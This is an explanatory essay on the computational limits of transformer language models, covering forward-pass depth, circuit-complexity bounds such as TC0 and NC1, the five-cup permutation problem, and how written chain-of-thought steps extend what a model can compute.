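# Do the computational limits of transformers explain what language models cannot do?

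## What could explain a failure, and how is a transformer's computation counted?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all of the well-known ones are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer performs a fixed sequence of operations each time it runs, and theorists have used this to prove that a single run cannot solve some problems. Trained models also fail in practice, at times on problems that look easy, but the theorems may not be the reason. Training may never have produced a method for the problem, the model may have a method that the question did not trigger, or it may have had too little computation to carry the method out. Telling these explanations apart requires understanding how a transformer computes and how to count its steps.

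### From text to a prediction

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole procedure in less than 50 lines of pseudocode. Text first becomes a list of tokens. A common word such as "is" is often one token, while rarer words break into pieces such as "ing" or "pre". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The result is a running vector at each position, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It holds a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

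The vectors then go through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. It computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" and a "value" vector from the current position and every earlier one, while a mask blocks later positions. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The attention part then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position. The feed-forward part is a small network that works on each position separately and adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

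One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. To produce a sentence, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. Because of the mask, the new token does not change the residual streams at earlier positions, and attention at the new position can use all of them.

### The longest chain in one forward pass

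Let x(i, k) be the residual stream at position i after layer k. This vector can depend only on the vectors one layer below, at the same position and earlier ones, as the formal definition in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) shows.

x(i, k) = F_k [ x(1, k−1), x(2, k−1), …, x(i, k−1) ]

Each link in a chain of dependent operations therefore goes up one layer. A chain from the token vectors (layer 0) to the top (layer L) has at most L links, whatever the position i. A longer input gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel, which makes the computation wider but never deeper, in the terms of *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

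It is easy to underestimate or overestimate a transformer's computation, and an exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong shows both errors. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, Wyeth (2025) argued that training on next-token prediction makes deliberation across tokens essentially impossible, and that a model can spend only a fixed amount of computation on each prediction. A commenter called hmys objected that later tokens can use the computation done at earlier ones. In hmys's grid of token positions (A to E) and layers, the vector at A1 (position A, layer 1) feeds directly into B2, C2, D2 and E2 through attention. Training therefore favours weights that compute things at A that only become useful much later. Wyeth agreed, but then wrongly concluded that a model can process a text in greater and greater depth as the text grows.

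Another commenter, williawa, pointed out that C2 can read A1, B1 and C1, but not A2 or B2. Wyeth asked how this fitted with Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, where the whole row of vectors to the left goes into the attention step and not just the original tokens. williawa accepted that reading and wrote the loop out for a model with two layers, with X0 as the row of token vectors:

- X1 = X0 + Attention1(X0)
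- X2 = X1 + FeedForward1(X1)
- X3 = X2 + Attention2(X2)
- X4 = X3 + FeedForward2(X3)

Each line uses only the line before it. A step can go from A1 to B2 but not sideways to B1, so every move to the right is also a move up, and the longest path is the height of the grid, not its length. The loop runs L times for every input. Wyeth accepted this and settled on a position between his two earlier ones, that a model can reuse most of its earlier work but gets no more than L layers to build on it.

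The model can start working on an answer early. In williawa's example, a prompt asks for 84 × 53 and continues with the words "Answer with". A model could work out the product at those two positions, well before it has to output a number. This extra computation may be useful, but it doesn't form a longer chain.

Whether a transformer's depth grows with input length depends on what counts as one step. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that "layer" is a loose unit, since a normalization step could be counted as its own layer or not. They instead count elementary operations with at most two inputs. Adding T numbers two at a time takes about log₂ T rounds, and attention sums over the whole input, so by this count depth grows slightly with the length of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models,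 their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, or 11,662 at the model's maximum input length. Going from a single token to that length adds 340 steps to the bound, or 3%. The rule that input length adds no depth is therefore still approximately true under this count, though it is exact only when each layer counts as one step.

### Counting for a model with 100 layers

The only way for a result from the top of the stack to get back to the bottom is for the model to write it down. The written token enters at layer 0 of the next forward pass and can go through all the layers again. Take a model with 100 layers:

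| Tokens in the prompt | Tokens written before the answer | Layer computations (positions × layers) | Longest possible chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 100,100 |

The last figure comes from 1,001 forward passes, one for each written token and one for the answer, with 100 layers each. The long prompt without written tokens takes about ten times as much computation as the short prompt with 1,000 written tokens, but its longest chain is about a thousandth as long.

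The figure of 100,100 is an upper limit, and a model may use very little of it. The chain reaches that length only if each token depends on the ones before it. If the model just wrote a thousand dots, they would add positions without making the chain longer. Each token also carries little information from one pass to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, whereas the vector it came from holds thousands of numbers.

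The count of L steps per written token applies to the standard transformer but not to some other designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss recurrent networks, in which information can also move from one position to the next within a layer, so the chain of steps grows with the length of the text. They also discuss models that feed their final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token.

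### What the fixed budget does and does not rule out

In 2023 Jonathan Marcus, who had built AI systems in high-frequency trading, drew a much stronger conclusion from the fixed computation per token. He compared two sentences for a model to complete. The first is about the richest country in North America and stops after "the United States of". The second must be completed with the result of applying SHA-1, a standard scrambling (or "hash") function, 500 times in a row to the string "abc123". The model does the same amount of computation for either blank. But SHA-1 has 80 rounds, each of which needs the result of the one before, so the second blank requires 40,000 rounds in sequence. Marcus concluded that no language model could fill it in, since otherwise every problem would be solvable in constant time.

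The conclusion does not follow, as one commenter explained. A given model does a fixed amount of computation per token, but a larger model does more. Some very large transformer could run SHA-1 500 times on short strings in a single pass, though longer strings would require a still larger one. An impossibility result can therefore cover a model of a given size, or a family of problems that keeps growing, but it cannot show that every model must fail on one particular question. (A model could even have memorized the answer.) Our 100-layer model would have to compute 400 rounds in each layer, so we can be fairly confident that it would fail, but this does not establish a limit for transformers in general. Another commenter replied that the required model size still grows as fast as the problem does, so the limit still applies in practice. For hashing, that seems right as an argument about the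 resources needed.

Marcus conceded the point about size but questioned whether training could find the weights for SHA-1, even in a network big enough to hold them. Any error makes a hash completely wrong, so gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps toward better answers, would have no partial success to build on. This is a better argument than the original one, but it concerns what training can find rather than what a transformer can compute.

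The other main reply was about writing out intermediate steps. Marcus had asked GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, to multiply a 3×3 matrix by itself, and it got the right answer only when it wrote out its working. But he thought that doing so was too slow and wasteful to change much. A commenter answered that people get around the limits of their working memory in the same way, and that a model that writes down intermediate results is no longer restricted to problems it can solve in constant time. On this view, speed is an engineering problem. Marcus said he was undecided.

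Marcus's explanation of the matrix failure relies on the total amount of work. Multiplying two n×n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ operations, and he estimated that a model can do about n² before it has to answer. But the nine entries of a 3×3 product do not depend on each other, and each is a sum of three products, so the whole calculation takes one round of multiplications and a short round of additions. A few dozen layers should be enough for this, even allowing for the arithmetic on individual digits. This was one informal trial, but if GPT-4 had enough depth and still failed, something else probably caused the failure.

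### Two meanings of "circuit"

In one of the replies to Marcus, someone imagined a "circuit" for SHA-1 inside a transformer. Two fields that study transformers use this word to mean different things.

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Complexity theorists prove limits on transformers by showing that a circuit of constant depth can reproduce any single forward pass. Any problem that is too hard for such circuits is therefore also too hard for a single forward pass.

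In interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, a circuit is a set of connected parts of one trained model that carries out one task. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) used the word for algorithms they found in the weights of neural networks by studying the connections between neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe an example in small transformers, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Induction heads only develop in models with at least two attention layers, because they need the output of an attention head in a lower layer. So a circuit in this sense also takes up depth and has to fit within L layers.

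A proof about Boolean circuits applies to every possible setting of a transformer's weights, so it can rule out an ability, but showing that a trained model has an ability requires examining the model itself.

### Four explanations and their predictions

A model may give a wrong answer because no setting of its weights could solve the task in the number of forward passes available. This is a limit of expressivity. It may also fail because suitable weights exist but training on realistic data did not produce them. This is a limit of learnability, and it is the doubt that Marcus ended up with.

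The model may also already have the necessary circuit, but the input did not activate it. "Circuit retrieval" is a working label for an input activating an existing circuit, and it has no settled technical definition. Finally, the inference budget may have been too small or badly used. This budget is all the computation allowed at answering time: the tokens in each attempt, the number of attempts, and any calls to outside tools such as a calculator.

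These explanations make different predictions about what would repair the failure.

| Explanation | More layers | More training at the same size | A different prompt or an internal intervention | More tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights could do it | Helps | No help | No help if the model still answers in one pass | Helps if the tokens carry intermediate results |
| Training did not find the weights | May help, if it makes the solution easier to find | Helps, given suitable data | Little help, as there is nothing to activate | Helps only if the model has learned the smaller steps |
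| The circuit exists but was not retrieved | Not needed | A small amount may be enough | Helps, with the weights unchanged | Helps only if the added text activates the circuit |
| The budget was too small or badly spent | May reduce the number of tokens needed | Helps if the model learns to use its budget better | A prompt may help by redirecting the work | Helps if the budget was too small, but not if the model wastes what it has |

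An "internal intervention" here means changing the model's activations while it runs. Activation patching, for example, replaces an activation with one from another run, position or layer.

In practice the predictions are harder to separate than the table suggests. Adding layers to a trained model changes more than its depth, so testing the effect of depth usually means training several models. He and colleagues did this with small transformers that had to combine a sequence of elements from a finite group (a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third). Without written steps, accuracy collapsed as the sequences got longer, but models with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences. A limit on depth would produce this pattern, but so would deeper networks learning the task more easily, so the result does not show whether expressivity or learnability explains the failure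 at any particular length. The theorems often do not show this either. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cautions that the bound it discusses takes effect only at astronomically large inputs, far larger than the prompts in its own tests.

An instruction to reason step by step changes the prompt's wording and also adds tokens, and either could cause an improvement. A fair test of retrieval therefore has to keep the number of tokens the same. Similarly, copying a vector from a late layer back into an early one gives the model extra depth, so if the answer then comes out right, a depth limit could still explain the original failure.

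Expressivity and budget also overlap. A model that must answer at once has a budget of zero written tokens, so its failure can equally be called a limit of depth or a shortage of tokens. A claim that no weights could do a task is therefore meaningful only for a specified number of passes.

A single fix does little to establish why a model failed. GPT-4 got the 3×3 matrix right when it wrote out its working, which fits a budget that was too small, but equally fits a model that had learned to multiply and add small numbers and had never learned to do the whole product at once. If a different wording had produced the right matrix immediately, with no working, that would have been evidence for retrieval as the cause. Success only after further training on similar matrices would have pointed to learnability.

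## What can a transformer of fixed depth not compute in one pass?

Five cups stand in a row, labelled A to E. Someone makes n swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. A transformer reads the list of swaps and has to give the final order of the cups in a single forward pass. Doing the swaps one after another takes n dependent steps, and the transformer has only L layers. However, it can do much of its work in parallel, so a list of more than L swaps is not necessarily too long. The theorems in this section concern how much a transformer can compute in parallel when the input keeps growing and the number of layers stays the same.

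The order of the swaps matters, so the model can't just count how often each one occurs. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The 120 rearrangements of five things form the group S5, and working out the combined effect of a list of them is the word problem of that group. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem easier, since every rearrangement takes at most four swaps.

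### Combining swaps in pairs

Two successive swaps combine into a single rearrangement of the five positions, which is the same whichever cups are there. A machine with enough parallel parts can therefore combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. It then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one rearrangement is left. For n swaps, this takes about log₂ n rounds. For 1,024 swaps, it takes 10 rounds, while going through the list in order takes 1,023 combinations in a row. Both methods perform 1,023 combinations in total, since 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023.

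The method works because five numbers, one for the new place of each cup, can describe the combined effect of a thousand swaps just as they describe the effect of one. The repeated hashing in Marcus's example has no known shortcut of this kind. To combine two rounds of SHA-1 in advance, a machine would need a short description of what they do to every possible input, and nobody knows one that stays short as more rounds are added.

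Ten rounds is far fewer than 1,023, but the number of rounds, log₂ n, still grows with n, and a transformer has the same L layers however long the list is. Could a better method track the cups in a constant number of rounds?

### Three classes of Boolean circuits

Complexity theorists study such questions with families of Boolean circuits, one circuit for each input length n. In the three classes below, the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

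AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. The depth must be the same for every n. For example, an AC0 circuit can determine whether any of the n swaps moved the cup in position 5. A small group of gates checks each swap, and a single OR gate combines the n results.

TC0 adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k (or at most k) of their inputs are 1. Suppose there are only two cups, and on each turn someone either swaps them or leaves them alone. The final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and determining this is called the parity problem. For each k, one "at least k" gate, one "at most k" gate and an AND gate can check whether there were exactly k swaps. An OR gate over all the odd values of k then gives the answer, so three levels of gates suffice for any number of turns n. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in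 the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n. The five cups belong here, because combining two rearrangements takes a small Boolean circuit of fixed size and the pairing method needs about log₂ n rounds. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is also NC1-complete, which means that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five cups. A constant-depth threshold circuit for the cups would therefore provide one for everything in NC1. With four cups or fewer, threshold gates and constant depth are enough. (The difference comes from the same property of S5 that rules out a general formula for equations of the fifth degree.)

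*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) gives another NC1-complete problem, deciding whether a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) is true. Checking that a formula's brackets match is easier, and some transformers can do it.

Each of these classes contains the one before it. Parity shows that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

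### Why a forward pass fits inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce any forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers. They assume that the vector at each position takes up at most c·log₂ n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. This is enough to store a position in the text, but not the whole input. Their proof builds the circuit one operation at a time.

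Most operations in a transformer take only one or two vectors as input. A string of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values, so the circuit can contain a lookup table with an AND gate for each possible input and an OR gate for each bit of the output. The table has three levels of gates, and its size is polynomial in n. Such tables can compute how well a key matches a query, multiply a value by its weight, or replace the entire feed-forward part at a position.

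A lookup table can't replace a whole attention head, because the head takes a weighted average over up to n positions, and n vectors together have far too many possible values. But threshold gates can count how many of n bits are 1, so they can add n numbers by counting the ones in each binary column and handling the carries. A circuit with a constant number of levels, D, can compute this sum whatever the value of n.

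For each layer of the transformer, the circuit needs three levels to compute the attention scores, D to add them up, three to weight the values, D to add those up, and three for the feed-forward part. Three more levels at the bottom produce the initial token vectors:

circuit depth = 3 + (9 + 2D) · L

With 100 layers, the circuit's depth is 903 + 200D, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. Everything the transformer computes in one pass is therefore in TC0, whatever its weights. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length.

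Merrill and Sabharwal trace this limit to the parallelism that made transformers so successful. Hardware can process all positions at once, and training on a huge scale depends on that. They suggest, more speculatively, that any equally parallel design will have a similar limit.

The limit on bits left open whether a transformer with more exact arithmetic could do more. Chiang answered most of this question with a proof that still works if each number has polynomially many bits, which could mean a million bits for an input of 1,000 tokens. The proof also works with no rounding at all for an idealized kind of attention that averages over the best-matching positions, if the model has no normalization steps. He acknowledges that no real system computes with such precision, but his result shows that coarse arithmetic is not what keeps transformers inside TC0.

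"DLOGTIME-uniform" in his title is a condition on how the circuits for different input lengths relate to each other. Without this condition, a family could have an unrelated circuit for each input length n, with built-in answers to problems that no computer can solve. The circuits in a uniform family must follow a pattern that a simple program can work out. The first TC0 bounds lacked this condition, and the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how later proofs added increasingly strict versions of it.

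### TC0 is a ceiling

Transformers may be unable to solve a problem even if it is in TC0. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, point out that falling within an upper bound of this kind means only that a task has not been ruled out. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the size of their vectors can grow polynomially with input length. In a real model, however, the vectors have a fixed size.

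Even so, it is useful to know which tasks are in TC0, because the theorem cannot explain failures on them. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that a transformer of constant depth cannot compute. This doesn't follow from the TC0 bound, since Chiang notes that adding two numbers doesn't even require majority gates. A carry reaches a column if some earlier column produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check all of these possibilities at the same time instead of working through the digits in order. Multiplication and sums of many numbers are also in TC0.

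### Hard attention and coarse rounding

The first proofs of this kind were about hard attention, a simpler type of attention in which each head uses only the position that matches best. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved, without any unproved assumption, that a transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity.

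His proof fixes a small share of the input symbols, here the turns, as "swap" or "leave" so that they get the highest attention scores in the first layer. Each head there can then attend to only a handful of positions. The proof does the same for each later layer, after which the output depends on at most c of the turns that are still open, where c does not grow with n. If the list is long enough, some open turn has no effect on the output. Changing that turn would reverse the order of the cups, so the model must be wrong either before or after the change.

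Even a valid proof of this kind may establish little about inputs of realistic length. Each time Hahn's argument removes a layer, c grows to at least c · (2^c + 1). Starting from 1, it grows to at least 3, then 27, then about 3.6 billion. So for a transformer with three layers, the argument proves nothing about lists with fewer than about 3.6 billion turns. A better proof might give much smaller constants.

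Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Hahn showed that in these models, changing one symbol (other than the last) in an input of length n shifts the final vector by an amount on the order of 1/n. As the input gets longer, the model can assign only slightly different probabilities after an odd and an even number of ones, so its predictions approach chance level. This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, since a score of +1/n for odd and −1/n for even would always have the correct sign. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

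Hao, Angluin and Frank later showed that transformers with hard attention stay within AC0. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the same is true of soft attention if each number has a constant number of bits. Neither kind of transformer can track even two cups as they are swapped. The usual explanation for the soft-attention result is that a running total stored at low precision stops growing. With three significant digits, for example, adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,001, which rounds back to 1,000.

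This depends on when the model rounds. The version that gets stuck rounds after every addition, but Chiang assumes exact addition with one rounding at the end, and he warns that such choices can change what a transformer can express. For fixed precision, *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) also finds an upper bound strictly below TC0, which rules out recognizing strings of n zeros followed by n ones. Hahn shows that a transformer with hard attention can do essentially the same task if the position vectors are suitable. So neither the fixed-precision nor the hard-attention transformer is simply a weaker version of the other.

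### What the theorem leaves open

The conclusion about five cups relies on the standard assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different, which current methods are very far from proving. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal need an assumption even to exclude satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false makes a given formula true, which most experts think is much harder than tracking cups. They mention that one problem can be excluded without an assumption. Allender proved in 1999 that uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to plus.

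Even if the assumption is right, the theorem implies only that any fixed transformer fails on some lists, which could have 20 swaps or 20 million. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer might solve the same problems easily on short inputs. The theorem also rules out only perfect accuracy, so a model that gets one list in a million wrong would not contradict it.

As with Marcus's hashes, a large enough model can succeed at any one length. Five positions allow ten different swaps, so there are 10^1024 possible lists of 1,024 swaps. A lookup table with a row for each list would give the answer in one step, but nobody could build it. With two rounds, a model could combine 32 rearrangements at a time, and each table would need 120^32 rows, or about 3 × 10^66. With five rounds, it could combine four at a time, using tables with about 207 million rows. With ten rounds, it could combine two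 at a time, and each table would need only 14,400 rows. Other methods may need less space, but these tables show how much width it can take to replace depth.

### How far 100 layers can go

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can recognize any regular language on inputs of length n if its number of layers grows slowly with n, and that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. (The brackets mean rounding up.) A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. Whether cup A ends up in position 1 is such a pattern, and the machine's states are the 120 arrangements of the cups. The proof uses the pairing method, and each round uses four layers. For 1,024 swaps, 45 layers are enough.

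There is also a version for looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. It needs eight layers for each round and nine at the end, so 1,024 swaps take 89 layers. But the same weights work for lists of any length, as long as the block can be repeated enough times.

Making the model wider helps much less. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with n. Such a transformer could track the cups through ever longer lists only if its width grew faster than any polynomial, again assuming TC0 and NC1 differ.

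Their result also says what a fixed number of layers can do. With d layers, suitable weights exist for every input of up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 symbols:

| Layers available for the swaps | Length that the construction can handle |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17 |
| 32 | 54 |
| 50 | about 1,200 |
| 80 | about 220,000 |
| 100 | about 7 million |

(The paper's introduction gives 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, which is about twice what its own formula yields.)

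The TC0 theorem therefore does not explain why a model with 100 layers would lose track of the cups after 50 swaps. With some setting of its weights, the model would get the answer right in one pass, even for a list of swaps far longer than most models can read. The failure must have another cause, such as training not finding those weights.

However, the construction uses idealized attention and devotes every layer to the swaps. A language model also needs layers to work out from English sentences which cups move and to turn the result into words. Every four layers used for other things halve the length in the table. If only 25 of the model's 100 layers are available for the swaps, the guarantee covers 17 swaps. A more efficient construction might handle more, but depth could still matter for lists of ordinary length. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained on a closely related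 task needed about 4.8 layers for each doubling of the length, not much more than the four in the theory.

The same doubling idea can be used to determine whether a network of n points contains a path from one point to another. Once the model has computed which points are within two steps of each other, it can compute which are within four steps, then eight, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does this with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 38 for 1,000 points. Its other requirements are harder to meet. It needs n³ extra tokens as working space, which is a billion for 1,000 points, and some of its attention heads have to look at later positions as well as earlier ones.

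Some problems probably have no such shortcut. One is computing the output of an arbitrary Boolean circuit, given a description of the circuit and its input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers whose depth grows with log n cannot solve this problem unless a conjecture even more widely believed than TC0 ≠ NC1 is false. A model could get around this limit by writing down intermediate results.

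### Composing functions

Two other results need no unproved assumption at all. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the birthplace of each of the same n people, and then asks where Ann's mother was born. To answer, the model has to compose two functions, one from people to mothers and one from people to towns. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer cannot always do this if

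H · (d + 1) · p < n · log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of values that each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each value.

The left side is how much information the final position can receive from the list of birthplaces. When this layer computes its attention weights, the final position contains Ann's name but not yet her mother's. What it receives must therefore be enough to give the birthplace of any possible mother, so it must contain the whole list. With n possible towns, a list of n birthplaces takes n · log₂ n bits. The argument counts only the bits that attention can carry, so it would hold even if each position could do unlimited computation of its own.

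For a layer like those in GPT-3, with 96 heads that each pass on 128 values of 16 bits, the left side comes to about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,400 people. GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048 tokens, too few to hold such a list. With a second layer the difficulty disappears, because the final position can fetch the name of Ann's mother in the first layer and use it to find the birthplace in the second.

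Chen, Peng and Wu extended this to any fixed number of layers in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, presented at the FOCS theory conference in 2025. They proved that a transformer with L layers and the usual mask on later positions cannot compose a chain of L functions unless its width grows as a power of n. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do the same task with exponentially less width. Their task is a harder variant of the birthplace question, so the numbers of layers and functions do not match that example exactly.

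The proof depends on the mask. Without the mask, a much smaller and shallower transformer can do the task. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a similar lower bound for transformers without a mask would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough. The power of n in the theorem also shrinks so quickly as L grows that the theorem sets no practical limit for a model with dozens of layers.

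This kind of bound does not apply to the five-cup problem. A rearrangement of five cups fits into one vector however long the list of swaps is, so any position can hold the combined effect of all the swaps so far. A function on n people has n entries, so a vector of fixed size cannot hold it once n is large enough.

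## What do written intermediate steps add?

A model that can write before it answers can track the cups one swap at a time instead of working out their final order in one forward pass. It can write the order after the first swap, read it back, write the order after the second, and so on through the list. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. For example, if the cups start in the order ABCDE and the swaps are positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, the model writes BACDE, BCADE.

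To write each new order, the model needs only the previous order and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 rows covers every case, however long the list of swaps is. After writing each order, the model can use all its layers again for the next swap.

If the vocabulary had one token for each order, n swaps would take n tokens. Specifying one of the 120 orders takes about 7 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry more than twice that. A model that spells out the five letters and adds a separator needs six tokens per swap, or 6,000 for 1,000 swaps. Writing out the steps is also slow, since 1,000 swaps take at least 1,000 passes in a row, while the pairing method takes ten rounds inside a single pass.

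### One token for each gate

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the same idea works for any Boolean circuit. They number the gates so that each gate comes after the ones it reads from, and the model writes one gate's output per token. A circuit with T gates therefore takes T tokens, even if every gate depends on the one before. For each token, attention fetches the gate's input values, and the feed-forward part computes the AND, OR or NOT. For example, suppose the first gate negates the first input, and the second gate computes the AND of that result and the second input. For the input 01, the model writes 1 and then 1.

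The theorem needs only a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per number, although the vectors must grow in proportion to log n to keep every position distinct. Its weakness is that the proof stores the wiring diagram in the position vectors. The vector at each position contains the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs, and the diagram can be different for every input length. Suitable vectors exist for each length, but the theorem is no evidence that training would find them.

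Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five things. One group learned only from the final answers. A second group also learned to output the partial result at each position, but never read these outputs back. A third group wrote the partial results and read them. Only the third group did well. The accuracy of the other two mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing one number out of five. The second group learned from the same partial results as the third, so the extra information in training does not explain the third group's advantage.

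Written steps also helped on long sums modulo 7, which are in TC0. An improvement from written steps is therefore not evidence that a task was too deep for a single pass.

### How much each number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write. They compared it with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can use roughly t² + n² steps to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens.

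The transformer has no tape, so to simulate a Turing machine, it uses each token to record what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The sum of the moves gives the machine's current position, and the model then looks for the last time the machine was there. But attention computes averages, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also storing 1/10 or 1/20. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) point in the same direction, so they match after normalization.

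| Tokens written for an input of length n | What suitable weights can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | No known concrete gain | Finding a path in a directed network, under a standard conjecture |
| About n | Track the five cups, or recognize any regular language | Recognizing every context-free language (nested patterns like those of programming languages), unless a method exists that takes about n² steps |
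| About n² | Find a path in a directed network | Anything that takes much more than n⁴ steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Everything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time | Everything else |

Li and colleagues' proof shows why log n tokens add so little. If each token is 0 or 1 and the input has 1,024 symbols, there are only 1,024 possible texts of ten tokens. A Boolean circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have produced, so its depth stays constant. This method fails for texts of n tokens because there are 2^1024 of them.

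The abilities in the table depend on four idealizations: each number has enough bits to store a position in the text, attention averages equally over the best-matching positions, no position can attend to itself, and the model can normalize a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The limits in the last column hold without the last three.

The model must also be able to look back at everything it has written. Recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size, cannot do this. In *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) proved that such networks fail at simple lookups in a long text even if they write intermediate steps. Adding a single transformer layer at the end fixes this.

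### The fewest tokens that will do

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that some tasks, including parity, require a number of written tokens that grows at least in proportion to the input's length. Their proof extends Hahn's argument about hard attention, which fixes part of the input so that each vector depends on at most c of the remaining symbols. Fixing a few more symbols for each written token then determines the whole text, including the answer. If the text is short compared with the input, some symbols remain unfixed, so the model must get some inputs wrong, as in Hahn's proof.

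The guaranteed minimum number of written steps is roughly the input length divided by c and by the numbers of heads and layers. In Hahn's version, c reached billions after three layers. If c is similarly large here, the theorem requires very few steps for inputs of ordinary length. The experiments are more useful, showing that transformers trained on up to 500 bits could learn parity if the text gave the running result at every third bit, but generally not with wider gaps.

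Computing the middle digit of a product of two N-digit binary numbers also requires a number of tokens proportional to N. Long multiplication takes about N² tokens, but the paper gives a method based on the Fourier transform that takes about N log N. Two-layer transformers learned this method for numbers of up to 16 digits, but failed to generalize without written steps.

Parity and multiplication are both in TC0, so these minimums come from hard attention and not from the TC0 bound. Amiri and colleagues argue that the minimums still matter for real models, citing earlier work by Hahn and Rofin on soft attention. A soft-attention transformer can represent parity, but only with weights so finely tuned that training rarely finds them for long inputs.

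Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, started from a different limit. They cut the input at an arbitrary point and restrict what can cross the cut to a summary of a few bits and a few tokens that the later part looks up. Computation on either side is unlimited. They proved that three tasks then need a number of written tokens proportional to the input:

- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
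- deciding whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of m
- finding a path in a network

Parity is easy in this model because one bit can carry the parity of the first part across the cut. With hard attention, a transformer needs many intermediate tokens to compute parity. Majority is hard in this model because a count of ones does not fit into a fixed number of bits, although a single threshold gate can compute majority. The minimum number of tokens therefore depends on the assumed model as well as the task.

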